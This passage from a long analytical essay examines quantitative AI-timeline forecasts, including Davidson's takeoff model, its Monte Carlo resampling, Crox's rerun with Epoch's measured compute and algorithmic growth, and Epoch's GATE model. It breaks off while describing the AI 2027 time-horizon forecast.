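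The rest of the model is an economy with three production functions, which the online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital, human labour and effective compute into output. At every time step the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, determines how many tasks AI can now do, assigns those tasks to AI, and calculates how much research is done. Better chips, better software and a richer economy then make the next training run larger.

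Investment grows faster after "wake up", which Davidson sets at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Before then, inputs to hardware research grow at about 4% a year and inputs to software research at 20%. Afterward, they grow at 17% and 25%, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

Davidson estimated the returns to research from past data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research gave about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. For software, data from image recognition suggested about 2.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of spending. He made a judgement to halve this to 1.25, following Cotra, who expected researchers to be less efficient at reducing the compute needed for a model nobody had yet trained. He wrote that using the full 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years.

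A simplified version of the software equation shows how the research feedback works:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The growth rate of research input is (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. If human input grows at 25% a year and effective compute at 100%, the AI term exceeds 25% once f passes about a quarter. Until then, more spending on people matters more than automation.

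The full model predicts a smaller gain from automation, because the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − f) and at most 1/(1 − f)³, however many AIs are running. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8.

Once AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips need a year to double cumulative research. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is above 1, software efficiency has more than doubled, so the same chips now run more than 2,000 researchers and the second doubling takes less than a year. Progress keeps accelerating until returns fall. If r is below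 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. After considering objections, Davidson put the chance of such a software-only acceleration at about 65% and guessed that it would last two or three orders of magnitude.

In the best-guess run, AI's contribution to research and output shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5. If the requirement for AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner, because the 20% point is lower and AI starts to help with research earlier. Evidence against wide gaps therefore implies a shorter takeoff but a later AGI.

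### How AI's weakness in 2022 limits the gap

The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson noted that estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. World output was about $100 trillion, about half of which went to labour, so automating 1% of cognitive tasks would have been worth roughly $500 billion a year. AI had evidently automated less than 1% of these tasks.

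The 20% point must therefore lie above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson judged that even AI trained with 300 times as much effective compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would fall short of 20%. If the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap between it and the 20% point must be under 36 − 27 = 9 OOMs.

His long summary also gives a tighter limit of 7.5 OOMs, derived from the 3 × 10²⁴ run alone. This is an error, because dividing 10³⁶ by 3 × 10²⁴ gives 3.3 × 10¹¹, or 11.5 OOMs, and the full report has 12 at the same point. The 7.5 would be correct for a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which appears in the full report as a rough floor for the 20% point from extrapolating AI's economic value, so somebody may have copied the wrong exponent. The error seems harmless, since the summary's table of evidence uses the limit of 9.

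Nine OOMs is a loose limit, so most of the estimate comes from analogies. Davidson guessed that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cross the gap, which suggests about five OOMs. Go suggests that one to three OOMs span the human range, because AlphaGo gained 300 to 700 rating points per doubling of training compute and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player. Brain size suggests about two OOMs. If a 10% larger brain adds around 4.5 IQ points, a tenfold larger one adds about 110, and a model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times the training compute. Davidson settled on four OOMs and said he would not be surprised by one or eight.

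David Schneider-Joseph, who reviewed the work for Open Philanthropy, thought that much of this evidence was a poor guide to the distance between the easiest and the hardest paid tasks. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he points out that AI had already crossed the whole human range in some domains while barely entering it in others, so the span within a single domain such as Go reveals little about that distance. Where such evidence does help, it sets a minimum, and several minimums should be combined by taking the largest rather than the average. He rated this problem as severe and suspected that the true gap was wider. The published report kept the comparisons within single domains and gave them a weight of three out of five.

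AI's weakness limits the gap more tightly when the requirement is lower, so Davidson's best guess was a gap of two to three OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁰ and five to six for 10³⁸ or more.

### Resampling the impossible draws

To apply this dependence across the Monte Carlo run's 10,000 draws, Davidson wrote down a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value for each parameter. Half of the samples fall between the first two values and half between the last two, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only the requirement is drawn from a full distribution, the modified version of Cotra's.

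The code instructions in Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model* describe the three values differently, as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. No sample falls outside the conservative and aggressive values under the first description, but one in ten does under the second. This matters for any later reweighting, which can only favour values that were sampled. Davidson's range for software returns runs from 0.8 to 5, so if the true value were 6, no sample under the first description would match it.

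The sampled parameters are also correlated. Spending tends to grow fast or slowly in all areas of AI together, and low requirements tend to go with narrow gaps and fast-growing investment. Davidson thought he had probably made these correlations too strong, which would exaggerate extreme outcomes.

Some draws still contradicted the present by implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks, or more than 5% of those in research and development. In these cases, Davidson kept the sampled requirement and redrew all the other parameters until the contradiction disappeared. Clipping would instead have moved the gap to the nearest permitted value, and ordinary rejection would have discarded the whole draw, including the requirement.

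The choice affects the results. In an invented example, the requirement is equally likely to be 10³⁰ or 10³⁶, the gap is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 orders of magnitude, and the 20% point cannot be below 10²⁷. The higher requirement allows all three gaps, but the lower one allows only the gap of 2.

| Treatment of impossible pairs | Probability of requirement 10³⁰ | Mean gap (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
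| Keep them | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Clip the gap to 3 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| Reject the whole draw | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Redraw the gap, keep the requirement | 0.50 | 3.0 |

Ordinary rejection treats the absence of advanced AI as evidence for both a higher requirement and a narrower gap. Davidson's method uses it to update only the gap and the other redrawn parameters. He explains in a footnote that Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements because advanced AI was not close, so rejecting them again would count the same evidence twice.

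That is partly sound, but the two pieces of evidence differ slightly. Cotra's adjustment concerned transformative AI, while Davidson's rule is the more specific claim that AI couldn't yet do even 1% of tasks. If her adjustment was too small to account for the difference, the 10,000 draws still contain too many low requirements and therefore too many early arrivals.

In the code, the 1% point lies about 1.47 gaps below the requirement. With a largest training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 1% rule allows a gap of at most 7.8 OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, 5.8 for 10³³ and 3.8 for 10³⁰, ignoring algorithmic gains since 2020 and any shortage of chips to run the AI. The last limit is below Davidson's best guess of four.

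This redrawing lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and shortened the median takeoff by about a year. In effect, Davidson applied rejection within each requirement, using a fact about the present that he had judged by eye and not measured. He then revised the results by hand, adding about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of under a year, mainly to account for sudden jumps in capability, and making takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for delays the model leaves out. His personal median stayed at three years, but his 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years and his 90th rose from 12.5 to 20.

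### If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026

The results are public, so anyone can keep removing contradicted futures without running the code. Among the 10,000 draws, the year of the first AGI has a 1st percentile of 2025.2, a 10th of 2029.1, a 20th of 2032.2, a median of 2043.2 and an 80th of 2070.6. If no AI meets Davidson's definition by the end of December 2026, between 1% and 10% of the draws will be contradicted and can be removed.

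The forecaster first estimates the share of draws in which advanced AI arrives by the end of 2026. That date is 1.8 years into the 3.9 years between the 1st and 10th percentiles, so linear interpolation gives 1% + 9% × 1.8/3.9, or about 5%. The forecaster rejects those draws, leaving about 9,500.

If a share p of the draws is removed, the new median is the old (1 + p)/2 quantile, here 52.6%, which is 2.6 percentage points above the old median. Each percentage point spans 0.37 years on average between the 20th and 50th percentiles, and 0.91 years between the 50th and 80th. Arrivals become less frequent over time, so the spacing just above the median should lie between these two values. The median therefore moves later by between 0.9 and 2.4 years, to 2044 or 2045.

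That shift is small. The model's online description gives a median of 2045 and Davidson's summary gives 2043, a difference about as large as the shift that conditioning on the three and a half years since publication would produce.

The near end of the distribution moves more than the median. The chance of AGI before 2030 falls from about 13% to 8%, and the 10th percentile moves from 2029.1 to about 2030.5. The fact that AGI has not yet arrived therefore matters much more for plans that depend on the next few years than for estimates of the median.

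Non-arrival is weak evidence because it occurs in nearly all the draws. AGI has not arrived by 2026 in either a draw with AGI in 2028 or a draw with AGI in 2090, so both gain the same 5% in weight. Non-arrival also provides little evidence for one forecast over another. Davidson ran the model a second time with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, and about 10% of draws in that run reach full automation by the end of 2026, against 4% in the main run. A reader who began with equal trust in the two distributions would end at about 52 to 48 in favour of the main run, which has the higher requirement.

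An event that most draws did not predict would be far more informative. Only about 12% of the main draws have passed wake-up, the point at which AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, by the end of 2026. If a forecaster concluded that AI had reached that point by then, she would have to reject about 88% of the draws, leaving about 1,200. Measured growth in compute is also informative when it is far from the growth assumed in the draws, as people found when they reran the model with newer inputs.

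However, she would have to decide what "readily automate" means for real systems. Agreeing on whether AI can do 4% or 8% of cognitive tasks is much harder than agreeing that it can't do all of them.

### Objections to the spacing of tasks

The spacing of the thresholds, which turns AI's weakness into a limit on the gap, has also drawn criticism. The two cases in the table of thresholds above illustrate the objection. If someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than she thought, but doesn't change her mind about the 20% point, she has to raise both the requirement and the gap by three OOMs. The code then lowers the 5% point from 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, so wake-up arrives about two and a half years earlier, even though she has learned nothing about easy tasks.

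The reverse case is just as odd. Suppose 20% automation needs 10³² FLOP and a trick then allows the remaining automation without more compute. The gap is zero, so all the thresholds move to 10³² and wake-up comes three years later.

One critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% are fixed fractions of the 20% point. With this change, wake-up does not move in either case. In the second case, AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier than in the best guess, compared with a little over one year earlier in the original code.

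Davidson's answer was that if tasks lie close together above the 20% point, we should expect them, other things equal, to lie close together below it too. That is reasonable, and the rewritten code has the opposite fault of making the two halves entirely unrelated. But the original spacing also conflicts with Davidson's own stated view, since he expected the stretch from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%. In the best-guess run, the first is 1.9 OOMs wide and the second is 4. Changing the spacing to fit his view brings AGI forward by a little over two years.

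The dispute also affects what we can conclude from the 2022 evidence. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and the same largest run, the 1% rule limits the gap to 7.8 OOMs under the original spacing, 9.6 under the critic's version, and 5.8 if the stretch from 1% to 20% is as wide as the gap itself. Changing an assumption that Davidson made partly for convenience can therefore move the limit set by a single observation by almost four OOMs.

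Schneider-Joseph also raised a problem with the measure of progress. The model multiplies compute by software quality, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same multiplier at every scale. He cited results in which transformers, the design behind current language models, improve faster with compute than an older type of network does, so their advantage grows with the size of the run. On those figures, going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would increase the advantage by a further factor of about 150, which efficiency measurements on small systems would miss. Several such advances before AGI would make the model's timelines much too long.

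He expected reality to differ substantially from the model, though he found it hard to say how, and he wanted the model tested. One test was to start it in 2012 and compare its next ten years with what happened, even though Davidson had partly fitted the parameters to that period. Another was to pick out its earliest surprising predictions, perhaps for around 2027, and check them then. Davidson ended his list of open questions with validating the model, and linked to these suggestions.

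## 2023 to 2025: observed compute and algorithms overtake the models' inputs

Davidson's model takes as inputs the growth rates of spending, chips and research before AI starts to help. These rates are the easiest part of the model to check. By early 2025, two and a half years of data were available, and effective compute had grown much faster than the settings assumed.

In the 2023 settings, the share of world output spent on computing grows by 19% a year, the share of that computing used in the largest training run grows by 55%, and world output grows by 3%. Together, these multiply the physical compute in the largest run by 1.9 each year. Davidson also assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which means it grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

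Epoch AI has since measured much faster growth in both parts. John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model used Epoch's figures of four to five times a year for physical compute and three times a year for algorithms. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives slightly lower numbers in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report that draws on Crox's work.

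| Growth per year | Davidson's 2023 settings | Epoch's data, as Crox used them | Epoch's data, in Alexander's retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest run | 1.9× | 4–5× | 3.6× |
| Software efficiency | 1.3× | 3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 12× | 10.7× |
| Effective compute in OOMs | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

Crox wrote that AI had been scaling five times faster than the model expected, based on the ratio of the annual growth factors, 12 and 2.5. But arrival dates depend on OOMs per year, and by that measure progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the model expected.

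At the model's growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the largest run would have gone from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2022 to about 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP by the end of 2024. Crox put the best systems of that time at around 10²⁷, which is 1.5 OOMs higher and nearly four years ahead of schedule. He made this rough estimate by working out the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from its size and training data, multiplying by three a year for better algorithms, and guessing the size of two closed models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their prices. About 0.9 of the 1.5 OOMs come from assuming the faster rate of algorithmic progress, so the estimate does little to confirm that rate.

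Davidson guessed that AI trained with 10²⁷ effective FLOP would automate less than 20% of cognitive tasks, and this guess held up well. When systems reached roughly that level of effective compute, Crox thought they could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and probably less elsewhere.

### The input that was most wrong

Alexander attributes the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that it would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

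Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, partly because nobody had yet trained a transformative AI to tune methods on, and partly because such an AI might need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control.

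Most of the error came from the choice of evidence. A halving every 16 months is 0.23 OOMs a year, which Cotra adjusted down to about 0.12. The later measurement was 0.48, so the adjustment accounts for only 0.11 OOMs of the 0.36 shortfall. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task and a hard one. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task for which most of the simple improvements had already been made, while many remained at the frontier.

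Davidson adopted the 2.5-year doubling time, called it conservative, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. He had in mind measured doubling times of one to two years. But tripling every year means doubling every seven and a half months, so his estimate understated the effect of the error.

It is less clear that the model's error on software was much larger than its other errors. With the settings above, the model underestimated software growth by 0.36 OOMs a year. It underestimated growth in physical compute by 0.28 OOMs a year if Alexander's figure is right, and by 0.32 to 0.42 if Crox's is. Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but left out that developers were running each training job for longer. He also writes that both expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. This may be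 a slip, because 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical compute alone, and Cotra's best guess of 0.36 OOMs a year is a factor of only 2.3.

A separate criticism matters more for conditioning the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Bio Anchors used fixed values for the improvement in chip prices and in algorithms, where it should have used distributions. This made the forecast overconfident, and Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast. It also meant that reweighting could not shift the forecast towards faster algorithmic progress, because the model included no faster rates.

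### The rerun

Crox put Epoch's measurements into Davidson's model by changing several growth rates:

- He raised growth in the largest run's share of computing from 55% to 150% a year, and from 110% to 150% for the period after wake-up.
- He raised growth in the people and compute devoted to software research to 140% a year, from about 18%.
- He raised growth in the share of world output spent on hardware research from 1% to 14% a year.

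He left the returns to software research at 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. Research inputs grow by 140% a year, a factor of 2.4, and 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3, which matches the measured growth in efficiency.

He also lowered the compute requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he thought that AI could already do some of the work of AI researchers. The model reaches full automation on the following dates.

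| | Requirement 10³⁶ | Requirement 2 × 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 | late 2028 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that compute and algorithms had both advanced faster than Davidson's model assumed, and that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of the original 2040. In Crox's table, measured growth alone brings the date forward only to late 2034. The remaining six years come from the lower requirement, which is based on a judgement about how useful AI was in 2024.

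Crox's dates, including the 2040 starting point, come from single runs with one value for each parameter, so they are not necessarily medians. The median of Davidson's 10,000 draws was 2043. Crox's runs also don't show how wide the arrival distribution would be after the update.

Crox attributes about half of the total shift to the growth rates. That is right if the growth rates are changed first, when they account for a little over five of the eleven or so years. If the requirement is changed first, they account for only three to four. Whichever change is made second has a smaller effect, because the first has already shortened the time needed to reach the requirement.

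The run in the top right cell of the table contradicts the observation behind its requirement. The requirement of 2 × 10³² assumes that AI trained with 10²⁷ effective FLOP existed at the end of 2024, but at the 2023 growth rates, simulated AI doesn't reach 10²⁷ until about 2028. Only the run with both changes reproduces the situation that Crox was trying to match.

### What overwriting leaves out

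Replacing the growth rates is overwriting, because the evidence changes only the growth inputs and the compute requirement keeps its earlier value or distribution. The growth of training runs from 2022 to 2024 gives no direct evidence about how large a run AGI will need, so leaving the requirement unchanged can look harmless at first.

Reweighting Davidson's draws could still have moved the requirement, because draws with low requirements tend to have fast-growing investment. A forecaster who gives more weight to the fast-growth draws also gives more weight to low requirements, so her median ends up earlier than overwriting would put it. How much of this shift she should accept depends on whether she believes the correlation, which Davidson himself suspected was too strong.

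Reweighting would also have been difficult in practice, because a few extreme draws would have ended up with nearly all the weight. Software efficiency that triples each year grows at a continuous rate of 110%. With software research growing 20% a year, Davidson's rate before wake-up, the returns to research would have to be about 5.5 to produce this, and the highest value he sampled was 5. Only draws that combined high returns with unusually fast growth in research could fit. Overwriting avoids this problem by using a value from outside the sampled range, but it ignores the uncertainty of the measurement. Epoch lists weaknesses in its estimate of algorithmic progress, including sparse data and the difficulty of separating better algorithms from better training data.

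Overwriting also leaves the forecaster to decide which input to change, because the measurements determine only the products of inputs. Crox explained the tripling of software efficiency by faster growth in research and left the returns alone. He could instead have left research growth at 20% and set returns to 5.5. Both versions fit the past equally well, but progress after AGI accelerates far more sharply in the second. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency 1.25 times in the first version and 5.5 times in the second. Separate research by Epoch supports returns close to 1.25, as in Crox's version.

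Crox made a similar choice about physical compute. Training runs can grow because the world makes more chips or because developers use a larger share of them for one run. He assigned all the extra growth to the share, since the AI boom had not yet led to a large expansion of chip production. But the model caps the share at 10%, so fast growth in the share ends sooner than fast growth in production would. When he raised the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff was about four months faster in his central scenario, which suggests that the choice had little effect on the results.

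Crox expected the measured rates to fall, because at the current pace a company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train a single generation of models soon after 2030. For his detailed scenarios he used a spreadsheet instead of the model. The spreadsheet slows growth in physical compute from 4 times a year to 2.5 times a year by 2030, and slows algorithmic progress half as much. He added feedback from AI to research by hand, and only for the last year or so before full automation. His central scenario still reached full automation in 2027 or 2028.

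### Moving the requirement instead

Crox changed the requirement to the value that makes the model match an estimate of what AI could already do. This is a form of per-draw calibration, applied to a single run.

Crox assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. His evidence was indirect. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, the best models scored about as well as human experts who worked for four hours, at around a tenth of the cost. Epoch had interviewed AI researchers, who disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but agreed that programming would come first. Crox also checked whether the low end, 1%, was plausible. One per cent of a researcher's pay of $500,000 a year is a little over $400 a month, and he thought companies would pay at least that for AI tools.

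In Davidson's model, about six orders of magnitude (OOMs) separate AI that can automate 1% of tasks from AI that can automate all of them. Crox calculated that 5.3 OOMs remained from a starting point of 2.5%. Increasing 10²⁷ by 5.3 OOMs gives 2 × 10³².

The estimate that the systems of 2024 used 10²⁷ effective FLOP hardly affects the date. If they had used 10²⁶, the same calculation would have put the requirement at 2 × 10³¹, still 5.3 OOMs away. At 1.08 OOMs a year, covering that distance takes just under five years, which leads to late 2029. The model's date is about a year earlier because AI speeds up research near the end. The date therefore depends on the growth rate, the share of tasks that AI can already do, and the effective FLOP gap.

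The gap between 20% and 100% automation is the most disputable part of the calculation. Crox kept Davidson's four OOMs, so the requirement had to fall. If he had kept the requirement at 10³⁶ and widened the gap instead, nine OOMs would separate 2.5% from full automation, and the gap would have to be about 6.8 OOMs, which is within Davidson's plausible range. Nine OOMs take a little over eight years at the measured rate, so full automation would arrive in early 2033, before counting any help from AI. Both versions fit equally well with AI that could do 2.5% of research tasks in 2024. Crox's version reaches full automation more than three years sooner only because he lowered the requirement instead of widening the gap.

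The 2.5% also doesn't match the milestone's scope, because it is a share of tasks in AI research, while the milestone covers all cognitive tasks in the economy. Davidson gives an example in which AI that can do 20% of tasks in the general economy may already do 40% of those in research. If 2.5% of research corresponds to 1% of the economy, Crox's method gives a requirement of 5 × 10³² instead, a correction of only 0.4 OOMs, or about five months.

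Crox also tried more extreme settings. In his aggressive scenario, AI of 2024 could already automate 10% of research tasks, the range from 1% to 100% is 4.5 OOMs wide, and growth doesn't slow. Full automation arrives by the end of 2026. In the conservative scenario, AI of 2024 could automate 1%, the range is eight OOMs wide, and growth in both compute and algorithms falls sharply, which puts full automation in the mid-2030s. Crox picked the three sets of values by hand, so they do not give a probability for any date in between.

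Davidson's second Monte Carlo run also changes the requirement, to a median of 10³¹ FLOP, but keeps his original growth rates. It compares with the main run as follows.

| Percentile of draws | Full automation, median requirement 10³⁶ | Full automation, median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

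The median moves almost ten years earlier, nearly as large a shift as in Crox's rerun, even though the table uses no growth data. A reader who sees only a median of 2033 or 2034 cannot tell whether the forecaster expects fast progress or thinks little more effective compute is needed. These two views imply different things about the next few years. In the aggressive run, effective compute grows slowly and each OOM brings a lot of automation, while with Epoch's growth rates and the old requirement, it grows quickly and each OOM brings less.

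### Which parameters matter most

Davidson tested the importance of his parameters by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute requirement had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the returns to software research. The parallel penalty determines how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. Growth in spending was not among the seven most important parameters.

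That ranking applies to takeoff speed but not to arrival dates. A wider gap, for instance, slows takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier. Growth rates also matter more for arrival than for takeoff, because they affect the whole period from today's systems to AGI, including the years before AI is useful.

Davidson's best-guess run reaches full automation in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ and a gap of three OOMs, in 2044 with 10³⁶ and four OOMs, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ and six OOMs. Raising the requirement by three OOMs thus adds about six years at his growth rates. At the measured rates it would add about three, if nothing else changed. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore matters less for arrival dates if progress is faster.

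A less familiar assumption, that developers can make up for a smaller training run by running the finished system for longer, had an effect of similar size. AI can often do better on a task when it has more computing time. Davidson cited an experiment in which generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thought this trade-off could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs or more, and including it made his best-guess date about five years earlier. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that use extra computing time to improve their answers, but nobody has used the results to estimate how much these models reduce the training compute needed for AGI.

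Measurements of growth barely constrain most of the parameters on Davidson's list. They constrain the returns to software only jointly with the growth of research, and they do not change the estimates of the requirement, the gap or the penalty for parallel research. Crox therefore needed a separate observation, about the abilities of existing systems, to update the requirement.

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander is less concerned about the requirement. Cotra had averaged several anchors, some based on the human brain and one on all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes her dates. He notes that AI has already passed a horizon of seconds on METR's measure without becoming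 transformative, which rules out the idea that such a short horizon is enough. He thinks that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. But agreement with current forecasts doesn't test the requirement, because AGI has not arrived and those forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

### GATE and the investment that a planner would choose

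In Davidson's model, the forecaster sets the growth of investment by hand. Davidson called these assumptions hacky and listed the model's lack of incentives to invest as a limitation. Epoch AI's GATE, released in March 2025, calculates investment within the model.

GATE has three parts that feed into one another. The AI development module turns money spent on chips and research into effective compute. The automation module turns effective compute into automated work, in two ways. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running AI adds more digital workers to the tasks that it can already do. The macroeconomic module combines AI, human labour and capital to produce the economy's output, which the simulated planner divides at each point in time:

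output = consumption + investment in compute + investment in AI research + investment in other capital

The planner chooses the investment path that gives the typical person the most total consumption over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption. Building quickly costs more than building slowly, which stops the planner from buying all the chips at once. The model also limits energy and hardware efficiency. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance what every dollar of investment will achieve.

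A forecaster can overwrite the growth of spending in Davidson's model because it is an assumption. In GATE, a simulated planner chooses spending based on everything else in the model, including the compute requirement, the returns to research, how easily AI can replace people, the cost of building fast and the value of future consumption. Replacing the simulated spending with real figures would make the planner's behavior inconsistent with the model. The forecaster can only search for parameter values that lead the planner to spend what companies actually spend, so one observation tests many parameters at once.

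With GATE's default settings, the simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI called extremely unlikely. Davidson assumed growth of about 3% a year without help from AI. GATE leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, so almost all the extra growth in the simulation has to come from AI and the capital that accumulates alongside it.

Actual spending is far too low for that. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The 2026 figure is around 0.7% of world output, which is somewhat over $100 trillion. Growth of 23% would add more than $23 trillion to output in a year, over 30 times what the four companies planned to spend. Even if total investment in AI were three times their budgets, each dollar invested would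 have to add about ten dollars to output within a year. A planner who expected such returns would spend far more than companies do.

Different wrong assumptions could explain the gap between the planner's spending and the companies'. In a simplified, invented version of the planner's problem, spending is proportional to the probability that investors give to success, times the share of the benefits they can keep, times the size of the benefits, divided by the cost of building fast. If simulated spending is 30 times too high, the forecaster could conclude that the benefits are 30 times smaller, or that investors put the chance of success at 30%, expect to keep a third of the benefits, and face building costs three times as high as she thought. Under the second explanation, but not the first, a clear success would make investors more confident and spending would jump.

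Three add-ons to GATE deal with reasons of this kind, and Epoch AI describes them in the documentation for its online version.

GATE's add-on for investor uncertainty replaces the simulated planner's perfect knowledge with beliefs that he revises as results come in. The designers expect this to reduce investment and slow automation. The planner's Bayesian updating happens inside each run and concerns AI, whereas a forecaster who conditions GATE on data would update her beliefs about the model.

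A company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit, because its rivals copy the idea. To model this, the add-on for research spillovers lets the planner undervalue research by an amount the user chooses, so the planner invests less than would be best for society.

The labour add-on concerns workers whose tasks AI has taken over. A model can assume by default that they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or alternatively that they all leave the labour force. *GATE* covers only these two extremes, because anything in between would require calculating where each worker should go, given when AI will automate the next task. If displaced workers cannot move, the tasks that AI can't do yet gain no workers, and partial automation raises output by less.

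Changing any of these settings could bring simulated spending and growth closer to the observed figures. A forecaster has no obvious way to choose between them using spending data alone, because company accounts do not distinguish investors who doubt that AI will work from investors who expect their rivals to copy it.

### Why conditioning GATE is difficult

Conditioning GATE takes a lot of compute because it has many parameters, and the more parameters a model has, the fewer random draws match all the data. If each of ten parameters had to fall in the correct half of its range, only about one draw in a thousand would qualify. That rate alone is manageable, since the FaIR climate model was run with 1.6 million draws, but FaIR runs quickly because it steps forward one year at a time.

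GATE cannot step forward in this way, because the planner's choices in 2026 depend on what he expects in 2040. For every draw, the program has to search for the best path over the whole period. Epoch AI warns that this search can fail, making predictions unreliable in some parameter ranges. It advises users who see a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result changes a lot.

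A person can follow that advice for a single run, but a forecaster with thousands of draws would need to automate the check, for example by solving each draw several times from slightly different settings and discarding draws whose solutions disagree. Without this check, conditioning could make the problem worse, because a failed search might happen to produce low spending in 2025 and 2026. That draw would match the data better than a correct solution and get a high weight. Even with the check, if failures are concentrated in one region, such as low compute requirements, discarding them shifts the arrival distribution for reasons unrelated to AI.

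According to the AI Futures Project, GATE reaches AGI in 2034 when its parameters are set to their median values. This date comes from a single run, so it has no range and is not the median of a set of draws. It is also not conditioned on spending or growth since the model's release. It is close to the late 2034 that Crox got from Davidson's model with measured growth and the old requirement, but it depends on a planner whose spending does not match that of real companies. Epoch AI does not present GATE's output as its own forecast. In the documentation, it recommends the model for studying the general dynamics of automation and describes the numbers as much less reliable.

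## 2025: the AI 2027 model and its fit to past time horizons

Davidson's model and GATE start from compute and rely on an assumption about what AI trained with it can do. The AI Futures Project started instead from a measured ability, METR's time horizons. METR published the first of these in March 2025, and within weeks *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolated them to support the dates in *AI 2027*.

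The AI 2027 model's milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its compute. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each ran the same simulation with their own parameter values.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

Each draw of their time horizon extension model goes through seven steps.

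1. Start from the current horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes, and every draw uses exactly this value.
2. Sample the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's is 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to two years. These are working years of 2,000 hours.
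3. Sample the current doubling time. The median is 4.5 months and the 80% interval runs from 2.5 to 9. METR's own data gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024.
4. Choose the shape of the trend. Lifland gives a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer. Jurkovic's chances are 50%, 40% and 10%.
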